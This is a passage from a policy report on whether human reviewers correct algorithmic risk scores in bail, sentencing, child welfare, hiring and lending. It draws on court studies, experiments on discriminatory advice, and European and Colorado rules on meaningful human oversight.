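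Kentucky has also tried automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without a judge's decision. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) found that the programme cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43%. The share who failed to appear in court rose by 3.3 percentage points, while rearrests rose by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed hearing is compared with days in jail. For this group, at least, removing the judge did modest harm, and it meant that no overrides could be applied unequally.

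### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for sentencing in July 2002. The legislature wanted to free up beds for violent offenders by keeping the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet on people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. If the total was below a cutoff, they ticked a box on the cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge could choose an alternative, for example probation, or ignore the recommendation.

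Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested the effect in two ways. They compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were much alike except for the tick. They also used cases from mid-1999 to mid-2004 to compare how sentences changed after the reform for offenders who were eligible for a score and for those who were not.

The tick affected sentencing. People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases where they received one. One judge compared using the score to consulting psychics, though in a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, about half said they always or almost always considered it.

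Overall, the reform did not reduce the number of nonviolent offenders behind bars. Judges seem to have treated the missing tick as advice too, so they were more lenient with people below the cutoff but more severe with people above it. Reoffending didn't fall either. The main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years, and other measures showed no robust change.

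Part of the reason is that judges were more lenient with young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier stays in adult jail or prison added nine. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare offenders under 23 from incarceration than older offenders with the same score and the same recommended sentence. The reform still raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but in a simulation of full compliance the increase was 15 percentage points.

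These overrides look like mistakes if they are judged only by later crime, because young offenders reoffend more. A judge may know that and still think that a 19-year-old is less to blame, or has more to lose from prison. People can disagree about which sentences are wrong, since the score predicts only reoffending and judges must by law weigh other factors too. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the score would have led to less incarceration but harsher sentences for the young.

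### Race in the Virginia courts

Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial gaps, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the half of courts where judges responded most to the score, sentences for Black defendants became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were harsher with them than with white defendants who had the same score.

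Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a later study by Yi-Jen Ho of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Ho found that judges sentenced Black and white offenders about equally harshly based on their scores alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges declined it more often for Black offenders, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white offenders. As in Kentucky, the harm came from the overrides. Stevenson and Doleac found a significant racial difference only among people above the cutoff, not among those recommended for an alternative, so the two Virginia studies disagree about which offenders judges treated unequally by race.

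Ho also reports that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative to jail, compared with 25.7% when the judge jailed them anyway. Ho concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending.

Those figures could also arise if judges correctly chose to jail riskier people whom the score had missed, because the jailed group would then reoffend more whatever effect jail had on them. Stevenson and Doleac found that for people near the cutoff, incarceration reduced reoffending over periods of up to seven years, which makes jail a less likely cause of the difference. But a second risk score that they built from the court records did not predict which recommendations judges rejected, so if judges had useful knowledge, it was not in those records.

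The largest weakness of the Virginia evidence is that judges often did not act alone. Most felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors negotiated many of the sentences, so an apparent override may have been a deal that the judge approved. The 2019 results also describe the first two years after the reform, when courts used a simple checklist that predicted reoffending weakly. Even under good conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

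### The one judge in ten who did better

To evaluate an override fairly, researchers have to know what would have happened without it. They can see whether someone released against the score comes back to court, but not whether someone the algorithm would have released, and the judge detained, would have done so. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed statistical methods to estimate these missing outcomes and applied them to bail decisions in one city. A 2022 draft describes it as a large mid-Atlantic city, and the data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

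The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 people, of whom 200 would miss court or commit a new offence. A judge overrides it and detains 100 of them. Choosing those 100 at random would catch about 20 of the 200, while choosing the 100 with the highest risk scores might catch 35. A judge who catches 20 has done no better than chance and has detained 80 people who would have appeared in court and committed no new offence. If another judge catches 45, she must know something that the score leaves out.

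About one judge in ten beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges made more use of relevant facts about the defendant that the algorithm did not have, and were less likely to overreact to striking events. Albright cites a related result from the same research, that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, even though that arrest gave them no information about the next defendant.

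An average over all the judges would hide these differences. A court that removed the power to override would improve the decisions of nine judges and worsen those of the tenth. Letting every judge keep the power would allow many useless detentions in exchange for a few good corrections.

The study covers one city, and its explanation of why some judges did better is only suggestive, because no experiment gave private information to some judges and withheld it from others. It also measures success by misconduct before trial, so some overrides that look like errors may, as in Virginia, reflect another aim, such as letting a parent go home to young children.

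### Wrong scores on the Allegheny hotline

Workers on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which reports to "screen in", or refer for investigation. They listen to the caller and can look up county records on everyone involved, including earlier child welfare cases and criminal history. These records contain hundreds of items, too many to use systematically during a call, so the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses them into one score for the likelihood of later harm. The guidelines strongly encourage investigating reports with the highest scores.

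For a time, a technical fault made the tool produce wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues used this fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They calculated what the scores should have been and checked whether the workers had followed the wrong scores, which were the only ones they saw.

Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that they could do this because the fault affected inputs about a family's earlier child welfare history, and they could see the correct history in the county's own systems. They also screened in some reports with low scores because of their experience or what they had learned elsewhere.

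This is good evidence that people don't always defer to an automated score, but it doesn't prove that the workers noticed the fault. A worker might have ordered an investigation because a caller described something alarming about a family, without suspecting that the family's score was wrongly low. The child gets the same investigation either way, but an agency that relies on its staff to report faults in the software needs them to notice those faults.

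The study's standard of correctness is also limited, because a recalculated score is still only a prediction. The study can show whether workers resisted a miscalculated score, but not whether they made the right decision about a child.

Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied racial disparities on the same hotline by analysing four years of decisions and interviewing workers. They estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in would have been 20% if the tool had decided alone. With the workers' decisions, it was 9%. Workers said they considered the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits.

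In Kentucky the opposite happened, and people made the gap larger than the rule alone would have. But the tool never decided alone, so the 20% depends on how the researchers turned its scores into hypothetical decisions. A smaller gap also doesn't show that the workers made better decisions, because they may have spared Black families pointless investigations or overlooked Black children in danger.

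*The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) criticised the tool for counting whether people had *ever* been in contact with certain public systems, such as the county jail. A family cannot undo that contact. A worker can disregard an old jail record during one call, but the record will raise the family's score again on the next call, which a different worker may answer. The workers' corrections therefore protect individual families but do not fix the tool.

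### Why the results differ

The studies gave their professionals different tasks. The faulty Allegheny scores contained errors of fact, and child protection workers could look up the correct facts in a few clicks. The bail judges had to predict better than a score that was working as intended, which is far harder when the future is as uncertain as Stevenson and Doleac found. Human reviewers may be fairly good at correcting factual errors but poor at outperforming a working score. SCHUFA's staff, too, could correct a file but not improve on the prediction.

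Whether an override helps probably depends most on whether the reviewer has information independent of the score. An Allegheny worker talks to the person who reports the concern, and the score contains nothing from that call. A Kentucky judge hears about the defendant from the officer who also calculated the score, and much of what the officer passes on is already in it. A bail judge can still have useful information that the score lacks. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept that its homeless clients in Kentucky return to court because the organisation helps them. A judge who knows that a defendant has such help can sensibly discount the points for a missing address. A defendant's accent or clothes are also outside the score, but the judge should perhaps ignore them.

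Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong, and bail judges get lopsided feedback. They hear when someone they released commits a crime, but they never find out that someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble and returned for trial. A judge could make the second mistake for 20 years and see only evidence that seems to support caution. Child protection workers have a related problem, because they may never learn what happened in a family they decided not to investigate. They have a chance to learn from the reports they do investigate, because an investigation produces some kind of answer.

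The same asymmetry affects what reviewers want. Albright (2025) argues that Kentucky's default changed decisions mainly by protecting judges from blame, since they could now point to the legislature's recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. Judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law, so the default mostly gave them no new information about the defendant. Yet it made them 30% to 40% more likely to grant bail without money in borderline cases.

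Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentences, but people convicted of rape received sentences about 24% shorter after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient, and several judges told them this.

More public pressure doesn't seem to improve overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced re-election. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, evidently because of the risk to themselves, and soon afterwards they went back to their earlier behavior. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

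Making overrides take some effort may also help. In Allegheny County, a worker who wanted to reject a recommendation to investigate at the highest scores had to convince a supervisor. In Kentucky, a judge needed only two words to override. In Virginia, a judge who ignored the tick did not have to explain why, because the ordinary jail sentence still complied with the guidelines. Having to give reasons could discourage overrides based on a hunch, but it could equally push a tired worker towards rubber-stamping, as the extra approval in CSG's plan for Michigan might have done.

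Workload is the least certain explanation. A bail call that lasts a few minutes leaves little time to discover a fact the checklist missed, but hotline workers are busy too. None of these studies compared the same people on quiet and busy days. They also did not vary information, feedback or incentives one at a time, so comparing the courts with the hotline can only suggest which of these three matters. Courts and child protection agencies also differ in what they count as a mistake.

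Human review before a decision is made doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will hear what only the affected person knows. A Kentucky defendant might have had an employer who would vouch for her, or have missed a court date two years earlier on the day her child was in hospital. Whether the judge heard this depended on the pretrial officer asking about it and then mentioning it in a call that lasted only minutes.

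## Experiments on reviewers: do people correct a discriminatory recommendation?

Comparing the American courts with the Allegheny hotline cannot show what makes a reviewer correct a bad recommendation, because the two differ in too many ways. In an experiment, researchers can give similar files to similar people and change only the advice. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, did this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from software that favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told them so. They followed it about as often as other participants followed software that ignored gender and nationality, but neither group followed the advice very often.

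### How the experiment worked

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues wanted real applicants whose performance they could measure, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as possible, and the average was 61. Each also played a trust game in which a lender would give them 100 points, an investment would turn these into 300, and they could return any number to the lender. On average they chose to return 108.

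The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well at each task. One version used age, education, income and an "interview score" based on a few questions about motivation and confidence. The other version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers call the first version fair, meaning only that it left out gender and nationality. They had first tried a statistical correction, but it did not protect against both kinds of bias at once.

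In the summer of 2023 the professionals acted as employers or lenders. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair system and 477 had advice from the discriminatory one. Before choosing, they all said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred.

Each applicant received an overall grade, on a five-step scale from −− to ++, and a separate grade for each characteristic, so a professional could see that an applicant had a poor grade for being a woman. The researchers warned users of the discriminatory system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told everyone who received advice that they could ignore it. The professionals earned more if an applicant they picked performed well, and applicants earned a bonus only if somebody picked them.

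### Equal adherence, but little of it

Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The advice had some effect, because a better grade raised an applicant's chances even after the researchers controlled for the applicant's characteristics. But the researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would follow the fair system more often than the discriminatory one, and this did not happen.

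The professionals rejected the system's recommendation in nearly half of the clearest cases. The Commission's announcement, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that they followed the two systems equally often but omits the 55% adherence figure. Without it, a reader could easily imagine them approving whatever the software proposed, as Cigna's doctors seem to have done. The low figure also weakens the comparison between the two systems, since people who barely follow either one have little room to follow the discriminatory one less.

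In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that reviewers showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. The table shows how much this worsened results, measured in points repaid on a 100-point loan for lending and in correct sums for hiring.

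| Task and system | Professionals without advice | Professionals with advice | Always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, fair | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, discriminatory | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring, discriminatory | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Professionals with advice did no better than those without it, and those without it did no better than random selection. The last column probably overstates the software's performance, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same 528 applicants.

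The discriminatory system also predicted more accurately in both tasks, so a professional who wanted to earn as much as possible had a reason to follow it. The experiment offered no reward for treating people equally. This may be realistic, since an employer who sets targets for profit or performance creates a similar incentive.

### Which way the advice pushed people

Without advice, professionals choosing between a man and a woman who were otherwise alike chose the woman about 54% of the time, although 51% of all the professionals had said they preferred men. They also favoured their compatriots, against whom coming from the other country lowered an applicant's chances by about 3.5 percentage points.

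With the fair system, the bias against men disappeared. The discriminatory system also moved choices towards men, and among male professionals it produced a bias against women. It is less clear whether it did so in the whole group, because Gaudeul and colleagues say in their summary that it introduced a bias against women, but in their detailed analysis they say only that it reduced discrimination against men. An auditor who compared the final shares of men and women might conclude that the discriminatory system had made hiring more equal.

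The nationality result is easier to interpret. Professionals who used the discriminatory system chose fewer Italians, in line with its grades. The researchers give conflicting accounts of whether Germans or Italians changed their choices more. The fair system did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians, since reviewers can still take nationality into account after seeing a grade that leaves it out.

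### Advice that people already agree with

In all three groups, the more strongly the professionals had said they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose them. Gaudeul and colleagues used this to test a theory by T. A. Khan that even unbiased advice could make discrimination worse. In their example, a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, but the employer will hire the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. Without advice, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. Accurate advice would correct that mistake, and the employer would hire the man.

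This effect did not appear. Preferences influenced choices about as much with either system as with no system at all.

That result also makes it harder to show selective adherence, which means following advice when it matches one's stereotypes and ignoring it when it does not. In their conference paper, the researchers write that professionals followed the discriminatory system more often when it shared their preferences. But this could happen even if the advice influenced everyone equally. For example, one reviewer might pick the man in 60% of pairs without advice, and another in 40%. If advice in favour of men adds five percentage points to both, the first will agree with it 65% of the time and the second 45%. Showing selective adherence requires evidence that the advice moved the first reviewer more. The JRC experiment offers some evidence of this, because the discriminatory system swayed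 male professionals more than female ones.

### What the professionals said

After the experiment, the professionals rated the discriminatory system as no less fair than the fair one, although the researchers had explained how it worked. How much they said they had relied on the advice did not predict whether they had followed it. An organisation will therefore probably learn little about its reviewers by asking them how critically they treat the software.

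The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers, nine from Italy and four from Germany. Seven of the Italians also joined group workshops. When asked about the system's recommendations, participants tended to side with their employer. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one German participant said. Another thought favouring applicants with certain characteristics depended on company policy. Participants said they would follow a biased instruction from their company even if they noticed the software's recommendation favoured certain people.

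Thirteen volunteers' answers are weak evidence about employers' priorities, and the experiment did not compare groups given different instructions from an employer. But the answers fit what happened in Michigan and the Netherlands, where staff applied their agency's policy. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024), who found that people don't necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm, perhaps because they shift responsibility to whoever told them to use it.

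The participants believed they were better than software at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities. One Italian who worked in finance reasoned aloud that an older German man probably had a well-paid job, given his age, education and country. That inference could be seen as drawing on experience or on a stereotype. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Bail judges also lack such feedback about the people they detain.

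### Earlier experiments with lay people and civil servants

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) report an online experiment from June 2018 in which 554 lay people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each participant read 25 short profiles of real defendants and gave a probability for each in steps of 10%. Some also saw a risk score, which the researchers had built from age, type of offence and criminal record. Participants earned up to $2 extra for accurate predictions. The researchers could check every prediction because all the defendants had been released.

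To measure the score's influence, Green and Chen compared the two groups' average predictions for the same defendant. If *c* is the average without the score, *t* the average with it, and *r* the score itself, the influence is

(*t* − *c*)/(*r* − *c*).

Suppose people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 40%. The influence is then 0.5, because the estimate has moved halfway towards the score. An influence of 0 would mean people ignored the score, and 1 would mean they adopted it.

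When the score suggested a higher risk, its influence on participants was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did when the defendant was Black. Both figures are relative differences, not percentage points. Even participants who could see the score predicted less accurately than it did, and the more confident ones tended to do worse. This experiment shows people adding racial bias to advice more clearly than the JRC experiment does, though the participants were not judges and their answers did not affect whether anyone was jailed or released.

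Predicting risk is also only part of a judge's job. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warned that a score could lead people to give more weight to reducing risk and less to other goals. A judge might then predict risk more accurately but make worse decisions, for example by undervaluing a defendant's liberty.

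In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc used three experiments in the Netherlands to try to distinguish automation bias from selective adherence. To test for automation bias, they compared how readily people followed equivalent predictions from an algorithm and a human expert. People did not defer more to the algorithm. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

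In the third experiment, civil servants did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more vigilant. But the officials may just have known which answer looked prejudiced, and even real vigilance could fade.

The Dutch and JRC experiments both found that excessive trust in software is not always the main problem, and both leave doubt about selective adherence among professionals. The evidence for it is clearer in a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, in which police officers followed a system's advice when it matched their professional intuition.

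### Explanations, warnings and the timing of advice

Every professional in the JRC experiment who received a system's advice also received an explanation of the grades and a description of how that system treated gender and nationality. Because no group received advice without them, the experiment cannot show how much either one helped, but together they were not enough to make people follow the discriminatory system less than the fair one.

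The explanations may even have misled some people. The researchers produced them with LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model with a simple list of pluses and minuses. Some interviewees concluded from the list that the software judged each characteristic separately, and that they could do better by considering how the facts fitted together. This was a bad reason to override the software, because it could also take account of such combinations, possibly better than they could.

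Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reviews earlier experiments with similarly discouraging results. Changing the explanation did not make people more accurate, and they did no better with simple models than with opaque ones. Telling people how accurate a system was did not reliably help either. They relied on algorithms even after reading that the algorithms were inaccurate, and they trusted supposedly accurate ones that displayed random information.

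In their own experiment, Green and Chen varied how they presented a risk score and how people used it, for both pretrial release and loans. Almost every variation made people more accurate than they were without a score, whereas the advice in the JRC experiment did not improve accuracy. But participants showed racial bias in how they used the score under every variation. They could not tell how accurate the score was, and did not rely on it more when it performed better. Better presentation can improve average accuracy without helping a reviewer recognise a bad recommendation.

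Awareness of bias might help more. Gaudeul and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Jussupow and others of how people react to a gender-biased system that explains itself. Only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied on the system less. Training reviewers about these stereotypes is therefore worth trying, but the study doesn't show that training works, because people who already know about stereotypes may differ from others in other ways. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend bias training for reviewers but did not test it. Experience with decision software was not a sufficient substitute for training, since more than half of the professionals in their study sometimes or often used such software at work.

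Changing when people receive advice is more promising. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people first made their own prediction, and the software then offered advice only when it estimated that the advice would improve on that prediction. These people responded more strongly to the advice and predicted more accurately than people who received advice every time, who often failed to notice when it was especially useful. Because the study compared occasional advice with constant advice, it doesn't establish how much people gain just from judging first.

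Occasional advice also has a weakness in cases of discrimination, because the software has to estimate correctly when its assessment is better than the human's. A system that has learned to mark women down may assign its highest confidence scores in the cases where a reviewer should ignore it. The 2022 experiment also raised the concern that people who repeatedly see a system's advice may adopt its biases, which would gradually make their first judgements less independent.

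In the experiments by the JRC and by Green and Chen, the advice took the form of grades or numbers. The results may not apply to language models, which can write a fluent paragraph about why an applicant is unsuitable. Reviewers might find such a paragraph more persuasive, or they might find it easier to check because they can compare its claims with the applicant's file.

### Reviewers who never hear from the applicant

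The JRC experiment involved small sums of real money. The professionals earned an average bonus of €6.00 in hiring and €4.40 in lending, and an applicant who missed out on a job lost a wage of €4.30. The professionals had no colleagues to answer to, and could not lose a good employee or face a lawsuit. The task was also short, with only twelve pairs to judge, so it can't show how a reviewer behaves after a thousand. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes or took more than 30 minutes in hiring or 44 in lending.

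Researchers also do not know how reviewers' behaviour changes with the number of recommendations they see. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) includes a mathematical model in which judges respond more to an algorithm when they see its advice in a larger share of their cases. The 2022 experiment on timing found that people responded more when they saw advice less often. Both could be right in different workplaces, but an agency that runs a pilot with scores on only a few files cannot safely assume that its staff will behave the same way when more files have scores.

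Lay participants are easier to recruit than judges and can still reveal general patterns. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) suggests using lay people's accuracy as a benchmark for experts, but notes that lay participants only make predictions, while experts make decisions. Field experiments avoid some of this problem. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), conducted in selective college admissions, describes the influence of algorithms on experts as "real, consequential, and highly contextual". If so, a result from hiring may not hold for lending. In the JRC experiment, human resources staff reported relying on the software more than bankers did, and thought it fairer.

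A more serious limit is that reviewers in these experiments had little information beyond what the software used. Overrides in Allegheny County seem to have helped because workers could look up correct records and speak to callers. The JRC deliberately gave its professionals only the six characteristics that the discriminatory software used, and one interviewee complained of needing a CV. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, the only extra facts participants had were the defendant's race and gender. These designs are good for detecting prejudice, but they remove most of what a human reviewer could contribute.

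The reviewers also never dealt with an applicant who objected, so the results provide little evidence about review on request. An applicant who objects might point out a missing fact or make an unequal grade harder to overlook, but might also make the reviewer defensive.

Researchers could test this by giving professionals a set of rejections, some of them wrong, and attaching the applicant's letter to a random half. They could measure how often reviewers correct wrong decisions and how often they overturn right ones, with and without the letter. The JRC experiment did not measure these two rates, which determine whether human review reduces errors.

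## Official standards for what a reviewer must know and be able to do

The EU regulators' guidelines on Article 22 contain only a few sentences on what makes human involvement meaningful. A company can learn little from them about how long reviewers need for each file or what their screens should show. Several data protection authorities have since tried to supply those details. They largely agree on what a reviewer needs, but their guidance is mostly not binding and does not set a share of wrong decisions that a reviewer must catch.

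### The Dutch authority's questions

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opened a consultation on a draft called *Meaningful Human Intervention*. It mainly covers prior review, though the authority considers the same points relevant to review on request. Most of it is questions for organisations, grouped under people, technology, process and governance.

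In its questions about people, the authority asks whether the reviewer has more information than the algorithm and could make the decision without it. It gives two examples of what a reviewer can add. A system flags an unusually large amount as possible fraud, and the reviewer sees that somebody misplaced a comma. Another marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The authority warns that if reviewers have no room to consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated.

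Under technology, the authority asks what reviewers see and in what order. A risk score in red can lead reviewers to presume guilt before they have read the file, and the label "potential fraudster" can bias the rest of the review. The authority suggests mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not flag, so that reviewers cannot assume there is something wrong with every file. The Dutch benefits officials had good reason to make that assumption, because they received the hundred highest-scoring claims.

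The process questions cover reviewers' time and their power to override. The authority sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. It also distinguishes permission to override from the freedom to do so, and gives the example of Polish employment offices, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into groups. Staff could change the result but rarely did. They had read in their handbook that the system recorded every correction, and a trainer had warned them that the ministry would check.

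Governance is about who answers for the result. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of the responses to the draft, reports a worry that organisations will blame individual reviewers for errors that come from wider choices. Some respondents also argued that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the algorithm in understandable terms. If they are right, better training and screens will not help with such systems, and organisations should not use them for these decisions. The draft took the more hopeful view that new techniques might provide enough insight.

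The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, under the same four headings. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) says the guidance "requires" manageable workloads and real power to override. The regulator's own announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes it more modestly as practical help. Such guidance can still affect enforcement. The regulator cites it in a letter setting out what it expects of the Dutch tax authority's automated risk selection.

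### Spanish criteria and European measures

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), groups the same requirements differently, separating the power to change a decision from the ability to judge it. A prison officer, for example, may know an inmate well and think an algorithm has overestimated the risk of reoffending, but has no power to change the prediction or the judge's decision on parole. A reviewer who can change a decision also needs training in the subject and in the system's limits.

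AEPD then looks at independence and diligence. An employer that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it, or may limit how many decisions they can dispute. Reviewers also need the relevant information, suitable tools, enough time and a procedure that lets them step in before the decision takes effect. AEPD calculates that someone who has to check 100 hundred-page reports a day would need to read 21 pages a minute. If software wrongly stops a passenger from boarding, even an excellent reviewer cannot undo the harm once the flight has left.

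The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adds a condition about motive in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). The paper adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the output, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning they want to prevent harm to the people affected. The EDPS illustrates the last condition with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set targets for volume.

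The paper also proposes that training include cases where the system failed, and that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. For important decisions, two people can judge the same file separately, so that the second doesn't simply confirm the first. An organisation with too many decisions to review can check a sample, but the EDPS notes that this finds mistakes only after they have taken effect and does not protect people outside the sample.

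The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) turns many of these ideas into specific items to check, including a maximum workload per shift, breaks after distressing cases, and the power to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS warns that the checklist is for self-assessment and is not a formal test of compliance. It adds that an institution should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human correction to avoid harm. This advice would have applied in Michigan, where 44% of the fraud findings were reversed despite staff involvement.

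### What the AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act makes some of these requirements binding for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A deployer that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must generally tell those people so. This could help the job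 applicants in the ICO's study, whose employers believed that a decision counted as human if a manager glanced at it.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the rights in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if software did not make the decision alone. But it does not entitle the person to a new reviewer, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

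The Dutch authority's April 2026 draft guidelines on automated decisions under the GDPR indicate what a useful explanation contains. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that people should be able to get the data used in their own case, the weight of each factor and any intermediate scores. The authority also cites an Amsterdam ruling that words such as "may" and "possibly" are unclear. The British employer that told applicants its screening "may be automated" would fail that test.

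People cannot yet rely on Articles 14 and 26. Both were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Council gave the amendment final approval in June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it may be of little use until the rules on those systems start.

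### Awareness as a legal duty

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier have criticised the Act's treatment of automation bias. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but much of the bias results from how deployers organise the work, and awareness is hard to enforce.

If a bank wrongly refuses a loan after an employee approved the software's recommendation, the applicant would have to show that the employee deferred to the software. But an employee who read the file and agreed with the recommendation would have clicked the same button. The bank can produce a certificate from a course on automation bias, and the software's provider can point to a warning in the manual, but neither document shows how the employee handled this file. In the JRC experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory system no less than a fair one, even when explicitly warned that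 it was discriminatory.

A defender of the Act could argue that a modest duty is better than none, since a regulator can at least check whether training took place. According to the Dutch draft, an Austrian administrative court has already ruled that an organisation must train and instruct its staff not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. But a bank would have more reason to change the workload or the screen if it had to limit automation bias than if it only had to make staff aware of it. Such a duty would require measuring the bias, and the tests below show why that is difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people use AI, and that deployers share the responsibility.

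### Colorado's right to reconsideration

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, a law on automated decisions that replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The technology need only *materially influence* the decision, so a rejected applicant does not have to prove that no human took part, which was the obstacle for drivers in Amsterdam and loan applicants in Germany.

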